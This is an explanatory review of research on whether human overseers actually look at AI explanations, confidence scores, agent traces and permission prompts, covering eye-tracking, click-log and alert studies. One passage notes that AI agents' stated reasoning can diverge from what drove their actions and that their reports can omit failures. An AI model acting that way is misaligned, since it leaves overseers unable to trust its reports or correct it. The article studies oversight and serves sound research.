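# Do human supervisors consult AI explanations, confidence scores and audit logs?

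## What does it mean to consult an explanation, a confidence score or a log?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an automated system and can validate, stop or override what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies that sell AI tools also rely on it when they tell users to double-check the output. An *overseer* is someone whose job includes checking an AI system's outputs or actions and who has the power to reject or correct them. Examples include a doctor who receives a suggested dose, a loan officer who sees a risk score, and a developer who receives a coding assistant's request to delete a folder.

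Few overseers have time to redo a system's work, so designers give them evidence for checking it, such as the reasons for an output or a record of the steps that led to it. This evidence can help catch errors only if someone looks at it. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that developers urge users to audit and review while giving them almost none of the means to do so.

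### A doctor and a developer

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 19 intensive-care physicians treated simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin as the patient, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. The nurse asked each physician what doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give over the next hour. A badly wrong dose of either can kill. After the physician answered, a large screen by the bed showed doses recommended by an AI system, and the physician confirmed or changed the prescription. The AI system was fictitious. The researchers wrote its recommendations and made some of them dangerous.

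An *explanation* is information shown with an output about why the system produced it. Four explanations appeared next to the recommendation. One ranked the five pieces of patient data that had contributed most to the recommendation. Another gave the predicted change in short-term mortality if the dose changed. A third showed the three past cases from the training data that had influenced the system most. The fourth described in words how much better the recommended action scored than the alternatives.

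That last panel comes close to a *confidence score*, which is a number, label or colour that gives the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. But a wide margin between options isn't a probability of being correct, so a system can score one dose far above the others and still be wrong about the patient. A real hospital system would probably also keep an *audit log*, a stored record of what the system did that somebody can examine afterwards. For the dosing case, the log might hold the recommendation, the time and the dose the physician then ordered, and its reader might be someone who wasn't present for the decision.

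An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. When a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing program, it reads files, runs commands and edits code for minutes or hours. Meanwhile, the developer can watch an *agent trace*, a running display of the agent's steps and stated reasoning. In software work, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the trace contains each tool call with its arguments, the result, and a commentary in ordinary language. When the trace is saved to disk, it becomes an audit log. The record is hard to read in either form. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, points out that the complete record includes abandoned searches and failed clicks, with no sign of which steps matter.

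Some agents also show a *permission prompt*, which asks the user to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, long showed these prompts by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated check would replace the prompts by default on most of its subscription plans.

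Unlike the physician, who judges one recommendation at one moment, the developer has to judge a stream. Mitchell and colleagues stress that it arrives faster than a person can review it, and note that the developer both wants the work finished and is supposed to interrupt it. The developer also can't rely on the trace alone, because an agent's stated reasoning sometimes doesn't match what drove its actions, and its reports can leave out failures. Sometimes the developer has to open the file itself as well as read the trace. Both are part of *verification*, which means using such information, or the underlying data, to check whether an output or action is right.

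### What goes wrong when nobody looks

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI output that is wrong. A physician who orders a dangerous dose because an AI recommended it has over-relied. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Nagendran and colleagues describe it as disregarding contradictory information, or not looking for it, after accepting the machine's answer as correct.

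Overreliance is an event that researchers can count, but they have to infer automation bias because it is a disposition. Either can occur without the other. A physician who studies all four panels and still accepts a bad dose has over-relied despite checking. A colleague who approves a good dose without checking it shows automation bias, though the patient is unharmed. Because the system is usually right, unchecked approval usually does no damage, which is one reason the habit can persist unnoticed for so long.

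The case for showing explanations depends on a sequence of events that Nagendran and colleagues describe. The system makes an unsafe recommendation and displays an explanation with it. The overseer notices something wrong with the explanation, or finds nothing in it that justifies such an odd dose, and therefore rejects the advice. This can't happen if the overseer never reads the explanation. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which advice swayed non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, while the explanation's quality seemed to make no difference. This suggests that an unread explanation may also do harm, because people may take its mere presence as a reason to trust the advice.

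### Access, attention and use

*Consultation* means opening or looking at an explanation, score, trace or log, whether or not it changes the decision. The word covers three things that studies often don't distinguish. *Access* is whether the overseer opened the item or had it in view. *Attention* is how long and how closely the overseer looked at it. *Use* is whether the information helped the overseer judge the output.

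People can open an explanation without reading it, or look at it for a long time without using it. A physician might open the mortality panel just as a colleague asks a question, then close it unread. Another might look at the same panel for twenty seconds because she can't make sense of the numbers, then follow the recommendation anyway. A third might glance at the list of patient data for one second and see that the system relied on an out-of-date blood pressure. This short look is more useful than the twenty-second one. When a study reports that people "engaged with" explanations, readers should check whether the researchers recorded opening, viewing time or use.

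### Clicks and opened items

The easiest way to measure consultation is to log clicks. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists the usual measures, which are the number of clicks on explanation icons, whether the participant opened the explanation, and, where several types of explanation are available, how many types the participant opened. A stricter measure, *information sampling*, counts only the opened items that are needed to check a recommendation. If checking a dose properly requires the blood pressure trend, the fluid balance and the kidney results, and the physician opens one of them, she has sampled a third of what she needed.

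Clicks can be used to measure access only when the interface hides information until a person clicks. The physicians' screen showed everything at once, so a click log would have been empty. Hiding the panels behind buttons makes access measurable but also changes it, because someone who would have glanced at an open panel may not bother to click.

A click log also doesn't record why someone clicked. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard for finding unfair treatment in a job-matching algorithm, logged their behaviour and tested their understanding. Counts of hovers, clicks and page visits did not predict how well people understood the tool. The researchers suggest this is because curious people and lost people hover over the same things.

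### Time

Reading time is a closer measure of attention, but studies often record how long a page stayed open instead. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment with 128 people in which adding written explanations raised the median time on a page from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate sample of 63 people, on the same platform and with the same instrument, explanations raised the median by 80 to 158 per cent, depending on the scenario. The timer also ran while participants entered their ratings, and they could switch to another browser tab. The researchers had committed in advance not to treat page time as a measure of mental effort, and the gap between the samples supports that decision.

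Even an accurate measure of time is weak evidence of use. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then made a final choice while a timer ran. Those who took less than two seconds over the final choice were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those who took more than twenty seconds. People probably lingered over the hard cases, and the analysis also includes participants who had no explanation to read, so the result doesn't show that reading makes people worse at the task. But a researcher who used time as a proxy for good judgement would have ranked the slower group above the more accurate one.

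### Gaze

Eye tracking shows where a person looked, even when nothing on the screen needs a click. The physicians wore glasses with three cameras, one filming the room and two filming their pupils. Software calculated the direction of their gaze, and the researchers marked regions in the video, such as the monitor, the chart and each explanation panel. They counted *fixations*, moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and measured total gaze time, average fixation length and blink rate, which usually drops when people concentrate.

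In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a related simulation study, physicians contributed eye-tracking data only if the glasses could detect their pupils and the calibration succeeded. Such exclusions shrink samples, and Nagendran and colleagues concede that their own sample was probably too small to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. Text also takes more fixations to read than a bar chart with the same message, so more fixations on the text need not mean more interest in it. For a coloured confidence label, fixations may understate attention, because a person can probably notice a patch of red at the edge of vision without looking directly at it.

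Most importantly, gaze does not show whether a person understands what they are looking at. A physician who stares at the mortality panel in confusion produces much the same recording as one who reads it and learns something useful.

### Asking people

What overseers say they looked at and found helpful is a poor guide to their behaviour. The physicians' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with the number of fixations on it. In the study by Verheyden and colleagues, seven participants named a graph of causes as the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for its intended task. Confidence is no better a guide. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which includes three user studies of agent traces, tested a redesigned display that made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

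Interviews are still useful because they can reveal motives that a click log does not record, but they cannot establish how often something happens.

### Decisions and planted errors

Another approach ignores the looking and studies the decision. For the dosing task, Nagendran and colleagues computed how far the advice moved each physician:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (AI dose − initial dose)

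A physician who starts at 200 millilitres an hour, sees an AI recommendation of 500 and settles on 350 has moved 150 of the 300 millilitres towards the recommendation, which gives a score of 0.5. Zero means the advice had no effect, and one means the physician adopted it fully. The score doesn't distinguish a physician who weighed the evidence from one who split the difference without reading it, and it is undefined when the physician's first dose already matches the AI's.

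For permission prompts the simplest figure is the approval rate. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex. It also grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and that concession matters a great deal. Write *h* for the share of requested actions that are harmful, *c* for the share of harmful ones that the user refuses, and *f* for the share of harmless ones that the user refuses anyway. Then:

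refusal rate = *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

We cannot distinguish the best possible overseer from a useless one by approval rate alone. Suppose that 3 per cent of requests are harmful. A developer who reads every request and refuses exactly the harmful ones (*c* = 1, *f* = 0) approves 97 per cent, the same share as a developer who reads nothing and refuses 3 per cent at random (*c* = 0.03, *f* = 0.03).

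Planting errors avoids this problem because researchers know in advance which cases are harmful and can measure *c* directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk, may have made the testers less careful, while knowing that they were being evaluated, though not on what, may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that would remove most prompts. Researchers should report *f* alongside the catch rate, because a person who refuses everything catches every error.

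When researchers plant a test in an explanation, its design determines what they can learn. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those shown it did not comply. This is good evidence that most of them had not read that explanation closely, but weak evidence about their vigilance. The instruction was in the easiest case of the set, where every participant had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on.

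Catching an error does not prove that the explanation helped, either. The dangerous doses in the physicians' experiment were deliberately extreme, and a doctor who knows sepsis can reject such a dose without looking at the panels. Verheyden and colleagues built biases into their data, and 42 of the 70 participants correctly named a disadvantaged group, but participants' scores on the test of understanding did not predict who succeeded. The dashboard clearly showed which groups scored worst, so people could pick the right one without knowing what the dashboard's scores meant. Researchers can credit an explanation with a caught error only if they have a comparison group that faces the same error without the explanation, and the physicians' experiment had no such group.

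## How much do people look at explanations?

In experiments, most people shown an explanation look at it for at least a few seconds. They look more closely at an AI system's output when it surprises them, but it is much less clear that they look more closely at the explanation. Evidence from daily work is more limited, but it suggests that people who handle many cases a day look at explanations more briefly than participants in experiments do.

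### Physicians and dangerous doses

The sepsis experiment comes closer to real oversight than the other experiments here, because the participants were specialists judging advice that could kill a patient. Nagendran and colleagues gave each of their 19 physicians six patients, four with a safe AI recommendation and two with an unsafe one. The first recommendation was always safe, so the physicians had no reason to distrust the system from the start.

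The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). For each explanation panel, the average was 94 times with unsafe recommendations and 75 with safe ones, but the sample of 19 was too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

Most of the extra gaze went to the recommended doses, but Nagendran and colleagues' averages do not support their conclusion that the recommendation accounted for almost all of it. If each of the four explanation panels gained 19 fixations, together they gained 76 of the extra 258, or nearly 30 per cent. Gaze at the explanations rose by a quarter in this sample. The study did not establish that this rise was real, but it did not rule it out either, and a larger experiment might well confirm it.

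The physicians did look at the explanations. The average fixation lasted at least 135 milliseconds on every surface in the room, so 94 fixations per panel come to at least 12 seconds, or about 50 seconds for all four panels. The physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI screen and its panels, compared with 12 for the patient, the monitor and the chart. The faster blinking suggests weaker concentration, so they may have skimmed the panels, but it could also reflect the difference between reading a large television and reading a paper chart.

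The physicians rated the panel of past cases only 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet relative to its size, it drew the most gaze of the four panels, about six times the level expected by chance. The ranked list of patient data drew about three times the chance level. Past cases take more reading than a chart does, which may explain why they drew so much gaze.

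For any given patient, the researchers showed physicians the same four explanations whether the dose was safe or dangerous. Because the explanations contained no flaw specific to the dangerous dose, we can't tell from this study whether physicians would have looked longer at an explanation that revealed the error.

### The same physicians in a second paper

The experiment produced a second paper, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which also circulated as a preprint. It reports on 38 physicians, but the researchers obtained eye-tracking data from only 19. Those 19 averaged 960 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 700 when it was safe, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 37 per cent more gaze at unsafe advice. The sample size, set-up and averages match those in the first paper, which indicates that these are the same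 19 people. The 37 per cent figure is therefore a second report of the same finding rather than a replication.

The decisions, however, come from all 38 physicians. If a machine were about to give the AI's dose automatically, they said they would stop it for 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts requests for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would probably have rejected the dose.

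Physicians did not look more at the vital-signs monitor or the patient chart after dangerous advice either. The paper interprets this as no visible attempt to work out what was wrong with the advice. That seems a little harsh, because they had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and had just named a dose of their own. They could compare the AI's dose with theirs without looking at anything.

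Physicians did, however, want a senior or second opinion more often in unsafe cases (57 per cent) than in safe ones (36 per cent). Many seem to have dealt with alarming advice by turning to a colleague. In the experiment they only had to say they wanted help, whereas on a night shift they would have to wake someone up.

### Dermatologists who disagree with the AI

A larger study of specialists also found that people look more when they disagree with the AI. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they judged 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. In the first round, an AI system gave only its diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again, and the system also named the visual features behind its diagnosis and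 outlined them on the image.

Without explanations, the dermatologists made 14.2 fixations per image when their diagnosis matched the AI's and 19.6 when it didn't. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. In both rounds, they made over a third more fixations when they disagreed with the AI. The reason is uncertain, because the dermatologists saw the AI's diagnosis together with the image, and the researchers identified disagreements from the final answer. A dermatologist might look longer because she disagrees, or she might disagree because she noticed something by looking longer. A difficult image could also cause both.

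The explanations added only two or three fixations per image, which at about 0.3 seconds each is less than a second of extra looking. The dermatologists may have spent longer than that on the explanations, since they had seen every image before and could have moved some of their gaze from the lesion to the text. Chanda and colleagues don't report gaze at the explanations separately, so we can't tell from the study how long the dermatologists looked at them.

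Average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent with explanations, though only 34 dermatologists did better, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The round with explanations always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Among the 25 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye tracker instead of using a webcam, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations than junior ones, whether or not they saw explanations. A specialist who recognises a melanoma at a glance needs less time on the image, so a short look isn't necessarily careless.

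The study also shows why fixation counts are not comparable across experiments. For first-round images on which doctor and AI agreed, the webcams recorded an average of 8.2 fixations and the dedicated trackers 19.4. The task was the same, so much of the gap probably comes from the instruments. The hundreds of fixations in the intensive-care study do not mean that those physicians looked many times more closely than the dermatologists.

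### What people look at less when they read explanations

People may spend less time looking at the thing being explained when they are given explanations. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking test of a prototype that gives advice on nurses' shift plans. Each participant used one version with explanations and one without. With explanations, participants looked less at the shift plan itself (a median of 63.5 per cent of fixations, down from 71.2 per cent) and more at the advice and its explanations.

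The paper suggests, optimistically, that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But a scheduler would discover wrong advice by looking at the plan, so a drop in looking could equally mean that people verified less. People may also have studied the plan for just as long as before and spent extra time on the explanation, which would lower the plan's share of looking time. Planting errors in the plan would help decide between these interpretations.

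### Students with a "why" button

People may look at an explanation by accident if it is always on the screen, but they have to choose to open a hidden one. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, studied this choice using a program that teaches university students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which every variable needs a value that breaks none of the rules. The program tracks how students use its tools and shows a hint, such as advice to use the reset button less often, when it predicts that a student is learning little.

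A button next to the hint was labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?". It led to six kinds of page, on topics such as the student's predicted level of learning and the rules behind the prediction. The researchers showed students how to use the button and told them that it was optional. Of the 30 students who had the button and received at least one hint, 24 opened an explanation at some point. Those 24 opened one for three quarters of their hints on average, usually starting with the first. An eye tracker recorded an average of 38.5 seconds of looking per hint received.

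These figures are high, but they leave out the six students who never pressed the button. If we count those six as zeros, the averages fall to about 60 per cent of hints and 31 seconds per hint. The other 24 ranged from 0.65 to 140 seconds per hint, so the average describes few of them. They opened about three pages each time, mostly pages about why the hint had appeared, and nobody opened the page that explained how the program calculated a hint's rank.

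Conati and colleagues asked the six students who skipped the explanations why they had done so. Some found the hint self-explanatory, and others hadn't wanted a hint at all. These reasons are sensible for a student but would be worrying in an overseer, because advice can seem self-explanatory and still be wrong. Students who said they enjoyed demanding mental work looked at the explanations for longer, which the researchers see as a reason to personalise explanations.

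The explanations seem to have improved students' opinion of the hints more than their learning. The researchers compared the 24 students who opened explanations with 17 who had no button to open them. The 24 trusted the hints more and rated them more helpful. Between tests before and after the session, the 24 made 49 per cent of the possible improvement and the 17 made 45 per cent, which is no detectable difference. This comparison probably makes the explanations look better than they were, because it leaves out six students who had the button but never opened an explanation, some of whom disliked the hints from the start.

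### Paid participants online

Participants looked at explanations much more briefly in Spillner and colleagues' online experiment on student dropout. In 44.8 per cent of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and the median time for the final choice was 5.9 seconds. An instruction hidden in an explanation was missed by 87 per cent of participants, but the researchers later judged that they had hidden it too well, a problem that doesn't affect the timings. The people who missed it weren't clicking at random, since they had all passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire and their answers were about as accurate as those of people who had done the task in a laboratory. The researchers had already removed the 8.7 per cent who failed the check.

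Spillner and colleagues found that participants took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first answer. They recorded that first answer before revealing the AI's, so their study is better evidence than the dermatology study that disagreement leads people to look. This matters for oversight because the most dangerous error is one the overseer shares with the system, and in that case no disagreement prompts the overseer to look again.

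How long people took depended heavily on the format of the explanation. Compared with participants who had no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long when the system highlighted the important data, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with written text, although all three formats carried the same information. Spillner and colleagues suspect that much of the difference is the time it takes to read a paragraph.

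The slower formats were also more persuasive. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, a text explanation raised the odds of switching to the AI's answer more than sixfold compared with no explanation, though the margin of error was wide. The text persuaded people whether or not the AI was right. Among participants with no experience of AI, 76.7 per cent switched when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. They spent the most time with the text but gained almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. Participants with AI experience did better, switching 51.1 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong.

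Adding written explanations does not reliably make people spend longer on a page. In the main sample of *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, they lengthened the median time on a page in five of seven scenarios and shortened it in the other two. The largest change was a drop from 60.8 to 43.0 seconds on a job-prediction page. The text may have spared people the work of deciphering the chart beside it, or they may have read the text and skipped the chart.

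### Why overseers may behave differently

Students and paid participants differ from overseers in some ways that make them look at explanations more and others that make them look less. The tutoring students probably looked more than an overseer would. The hints were about their own behaviour, which interests almost anyone, and the students received only 2.6 of them on average in a session of up to three hours. Conati and colleagues also suspect that the students' background in computer science made them more curious about how the program worked, whereas a loan officer who has already handled hundreds of applications that month has little of that curiosity left.

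The online participants may have looked at the explanations less than an overseer would. They had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, never learned which answers were right, and could leave as soon as they finished. A physician or a loan officer can hurt someone by accepting bad advice and may have to answer for it. On the other hand, the online participants made only 15 decisions each, so they had little time to develop a habit of approving whatever they were shown.

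A specialist may consult explanations less than a student and still catch more errors, because she can spot some without help. But she can only do this when an error is large enough to stand out, and explanations would be most useful for the errors that aren't.

Even the physicians' 12 seconds or so per panel is probably more than the same explanations would get in routine use. The physicians carried a laptop in a backpack while a member of the research team recorded their answers, and nobody hurried them. On a real ward, alarms and other patients would have competed for their attention.

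### Alerts in hospitals

Observing overseers at their ordinary work would be better. Nobody seems to have published usage logs of explanation panels from a clinical AI tool in daily use, so we have no good figure for how often practising doctors open them. This gap is strange, because software that puts an explanation behind a button can easily record every click.

The nearest substitute comes from pop-up alerts in electronic health records, which interrupt a clinician with a warning, for example that two drugs may interact. As with AI explanations, a busy professional has to stop and read something a computer has produced before carrying on, though fixed rules usually generate these alerts, so they don't explain an AI system's output. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure of the time between an alert's appearance and its dismissal. Across about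 26,000 drug-interaction alerts, the median was 8 seconds, and the most frequent alerts got less time than those that had appeared only once.

Times were shorter still for the 75 most common pop-up alerts at the Duke University Health System in the United States between June 2015 and November 2016. Staff closed 67 per cent of inpatient alerts and 39 per cent of outpatient alerts in under three seconds, which is enough time to read about a dozen words. Alerts about patient safety stayed open longer, with a median of 5.2 seconds, so clinicians did distinguish between kinds of alert. The median clinician spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts and 28 seconds on outpatient ones.

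These dwell times are upper limits on reading time, because they include any time a clinician spends looking elsewhere. A fast dismissal may still be reasonable, since many common alerts aren't urgent and someone who has seen the same warning fifty times knows what it says. Dwell time can't distinguish that clinician from one who would have dismissed a new and serious warning just as quickly.

### Autopilots and insurance claims

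Airline pilots have long supervised automation. An autopilot has modes that control the aircraft's speed or path in different ways, and a small cockpit display shows which modes are active. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) recorded the gaze of 20 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about an hour. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode display. They often failed to confirm a mode they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode on its own. Sometimes they looked at the display but did not understand what the new mode would do to the aircraft.

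The pilots watched what the aircraft was doing and gave less attention to the mode display, which would have shown them what it was about to do. They were trained professionals, and monitoring is a central part of their job, so lack of skill or motivation is unlikely to be why they under-used the display. A mode display serves a similar purpose to an explanation, though it shows only the automation's current state and not the reasons for it.

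The shortest review times come from health insurance. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the American investigative news organisation ProPublica, describes a system at the insurer Cigna that compared diagnoses with the tests and procedures on a claim and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed off on the denials. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

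Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't stop anyone from receiving care, because it runs after treatment. The 1.2 seconds is an average over denials that doctors signed in batches, so it doesn't measure how long anyone looked at a particular case. Doctors may not have looked at most cases individually. The distinction matters little for oversight, because nobody can open a patient's file and check a denial in 1.2 seconds. The case is better evidence of how an employer organises work than of how much attention a doctor can give.

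*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) offers a reason why evidence from daily work is so scarce. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people about how organisations use explanations of machine-learning models. They found that most explanations went to engineers, who used them to find faults in the models, and few reached the people the models affected. An engineer looking for a fault has set aside time to study explanations and usually already suspects that something is wrong. An overseer with a queue of cases has neither that time nor that suspicion. A company can therefore truthfully report heavy use of explanations because its engineers use them, even if its overseers never open one.

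The table lists the measurements of looking from these studies. Fixation counts are comparable only within a row.

| Study | People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | 19 intensive-care physicians | Fixations per case, unsafe and safe advice | AI screen: 962 and 704; each explanation: 94 and 75, not a clear difference |
| *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* | 38 intensive-care physicians, 19 of them with gaze data (almost certainly the same 19) | Fixations; stated decision to stop the AI's dose | 37% more fixations on the AI screen for unsafe advice; stopped 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe doses |
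| Chanda and colleagues | 76 dermatologists | Fixations per image, disagreeing and agreeing with the AI | With explanations: 22.7 and 16.7; without: 19.6 and 14.2 |
| *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* | Users of a scheduling prototype | Share of fixations on the shift plan | Median 71.2% without explanations, 63.5% with them |
| Conati and colleagues | 30 university students | Opening an explanation; gaze time | 24 opened at least one; those 24 did so for 75% of hints and looked for 38.5 seconds per hint |
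| Spillner and colleagues | 283 paid online participants | Time on the explanation; hidden instruction | Under 5 seconds in 44.8% of cases; 87% of those tested missed the instruction |
| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | 128 people | Median time on page, including ratings | 21.4 seconds without written explanations, 22.7 with them |
| McDaniel and colleagues | Prescribers who received drug-interaction alerts | Time until dismissal | Median 8 seconds |
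| Duke University Health System records | Clinicians who received common pop-up alerts | Time until dismissal | Under 3 seconds for 67% of inpatient and 39% of outpatient alerts |
| Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens | 20 airline pilots in a simulator | Gaze at cockpit displays | Much less gaze at the mode display than at basic flight information |
| ProPublica | Doctors reviewing claims at Cigna | Average time per denied claim | 1.2 seconds |

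## Do confidence scores change where people look?

A confidence score takes less time to read than an explanation, which matters to an overseer with a long queue. If she has more outputs than she can examine, the score can help her pick which ones to open. She can also read it alongside the explanation and the underlying data when she examines an output.

Most experiments on checking study which cases people choose to check. They suggest that people check or correct flagged items more, as long as those items could plausibly be wrong. None of the experiments below tracked gaze, so the evidence that people looked at the scores is indirect and comes from changes in their clicks, searches and edits.

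### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 outputs marked 90 per cent sure, about 90 should be right. In symbols, for every score *s*:

P(output is right | score = *s*) = *s*

If a system assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 outputs but only 70 are right, it is overconfident, and an overseer who trusts the scores will check too little. Calibration describes a group of outputs, so even with perfectly calibrated scores, the overseer can't tell from the scores which ten of the 100 are wrong.

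A confidence score helps an overseer choose which cases to check only if it is lower, on average, for wrong outputs than for right ones. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A system that is right nine times out of ten could mark every output 90 per cent and be perfectly calibrated, but the overseer would have no reason to open one case before another. An overconfident score can still help her choose, though it will mislead her about when she can safely stop checking.

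### Alarms with two levels

Control-room operators faced this problem long before chatbots. Designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, which produces many false alarms. Operators respond by ignoring the alarms or checking every one. In the 1980s researchers proposed *likelihood alarms*, which use different signals for probable and merely possible faults.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested the idea on 60 people who ran a simulated chemical plant. Every eight seconds, a system inspected a container and showed a green light if it found no fault or a red light if it found signs of one. For some participants, the system also had an amber light, which meant the container was possibly faulty. Some could also click to see the raw data, which showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Meanwhile,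 everyone had to calculate orders for chemicals, so each check took time away from that work.

Both systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. In the simpler system, all 68 were red. In the graded system, 16 were red, of which 14 were correct, and 52 were amber. Participants with the simpler system checked the raw data for 92 per cent of their alerts. Those with the graded system checked 92 per cent of the amber alerts but only 37 per cent of the red ones. Grading reduced the total from about 63 checks to about 54 because participants skipped most of the red alerts, which were usually correct. It didn't increase checking of doubtful cases, since people were already checking nearly all of them without it.

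This saving did no detectable harm. When people could see the raw data, they made about equally few wrong decisions with either system, and those with graded alarms got more orders right. But conditions were unusually favourable. Participants had practised on 60 containers and heard a signal after each wrong decision, so they had learned how far to trust each colour. Few overseers get that kind of training. Checks were also quick and conclusive, and Wiczorek and Manzey concede that operators in a real plant would find the data harder to reach and interpret. The researchers counted checks only after alerts, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone checked the containers marked green.

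### Coloured boxes on street scenes

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did with the items that an AI system was sure about. Companies that train driving software need images with a tightly fitting box around every vehicle and pedestrian. An AI system draws the boxes, and human annotators correct them. In the experiment, 120 people did this work. Some saw plain boxes, while others saw boxes with borders colored on a scale from blue, where the system was more certain of the box's position, to red, where it was less certain.

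The colours reversed the relationship between the system's uncertainty and annotators' edits. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the uncertainty lowered the odds of an edit by about 36 per cent when the boxes were plain, but raised them by about 33 per cent when the boxes were coloured. Without the colours, annotators adjusted boxes that already fitted well and left alone many that didn't.

Before annotators made any corrections, the boxes' average overlap with the correct position was 86.9 per cent. Annotators raised it to 88.3 per cent without the colours and 89.0 per cent with them. The colours therefore increased the annotators' improvement by about half, from 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Annotators also seemed to work slightly faster with the colours, though this was clear only on the harder images.

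People corrected the confident boxes less. They probably also inspected them less, but this isn't certain, because people can inspect a box without editing it.

### Highlights in AI-written code

People don't follow every highlight. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three faulty drafts of AI-written code and ten minutes to fix each. One draft had no highlights. Another highlighted code with a low *generation probability*, meaning the model had been relatively unlikely to produce that text at that point. The third highlighted code that other programmers had usually changed when correcting the same draft.

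Highlights based on other programmers' edits had a large effect. Programmers changed 64.7 per cent of the marked code, compared with 46.5 per cent of the same code without highlights. Highlights based on generation probability had hardly any effect. Programmers changed 26.1 per cent of the code marked this way, compared with 23.2 per cent of the same code without highlights. One programmer said of these highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

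The programmer had a point, since a model may give a variable's name a low probability simply because a dozen other names would do as well. Generation probability measures how many ways the model could have continued, not whether the code works. Highlights based on edits marked real mistakes much more often, but only because people had already found those mistakes. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet, so its highlights would probably be worse.

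Even the good highlights did not detectably improve correctness, though programmers finished about a minute sooner with them than with the probability-based ones. It is unclear whether they neglected the unmarked code. They left 87.1 per cent of it unchanged, compared with 79.3 per cent of all code in the drafts without highlights, but the second figure includes the error-prone pieces, so it would be lower even if programmers had checked the unmarked code just as carefully.

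### Red and green figures in chatbot search

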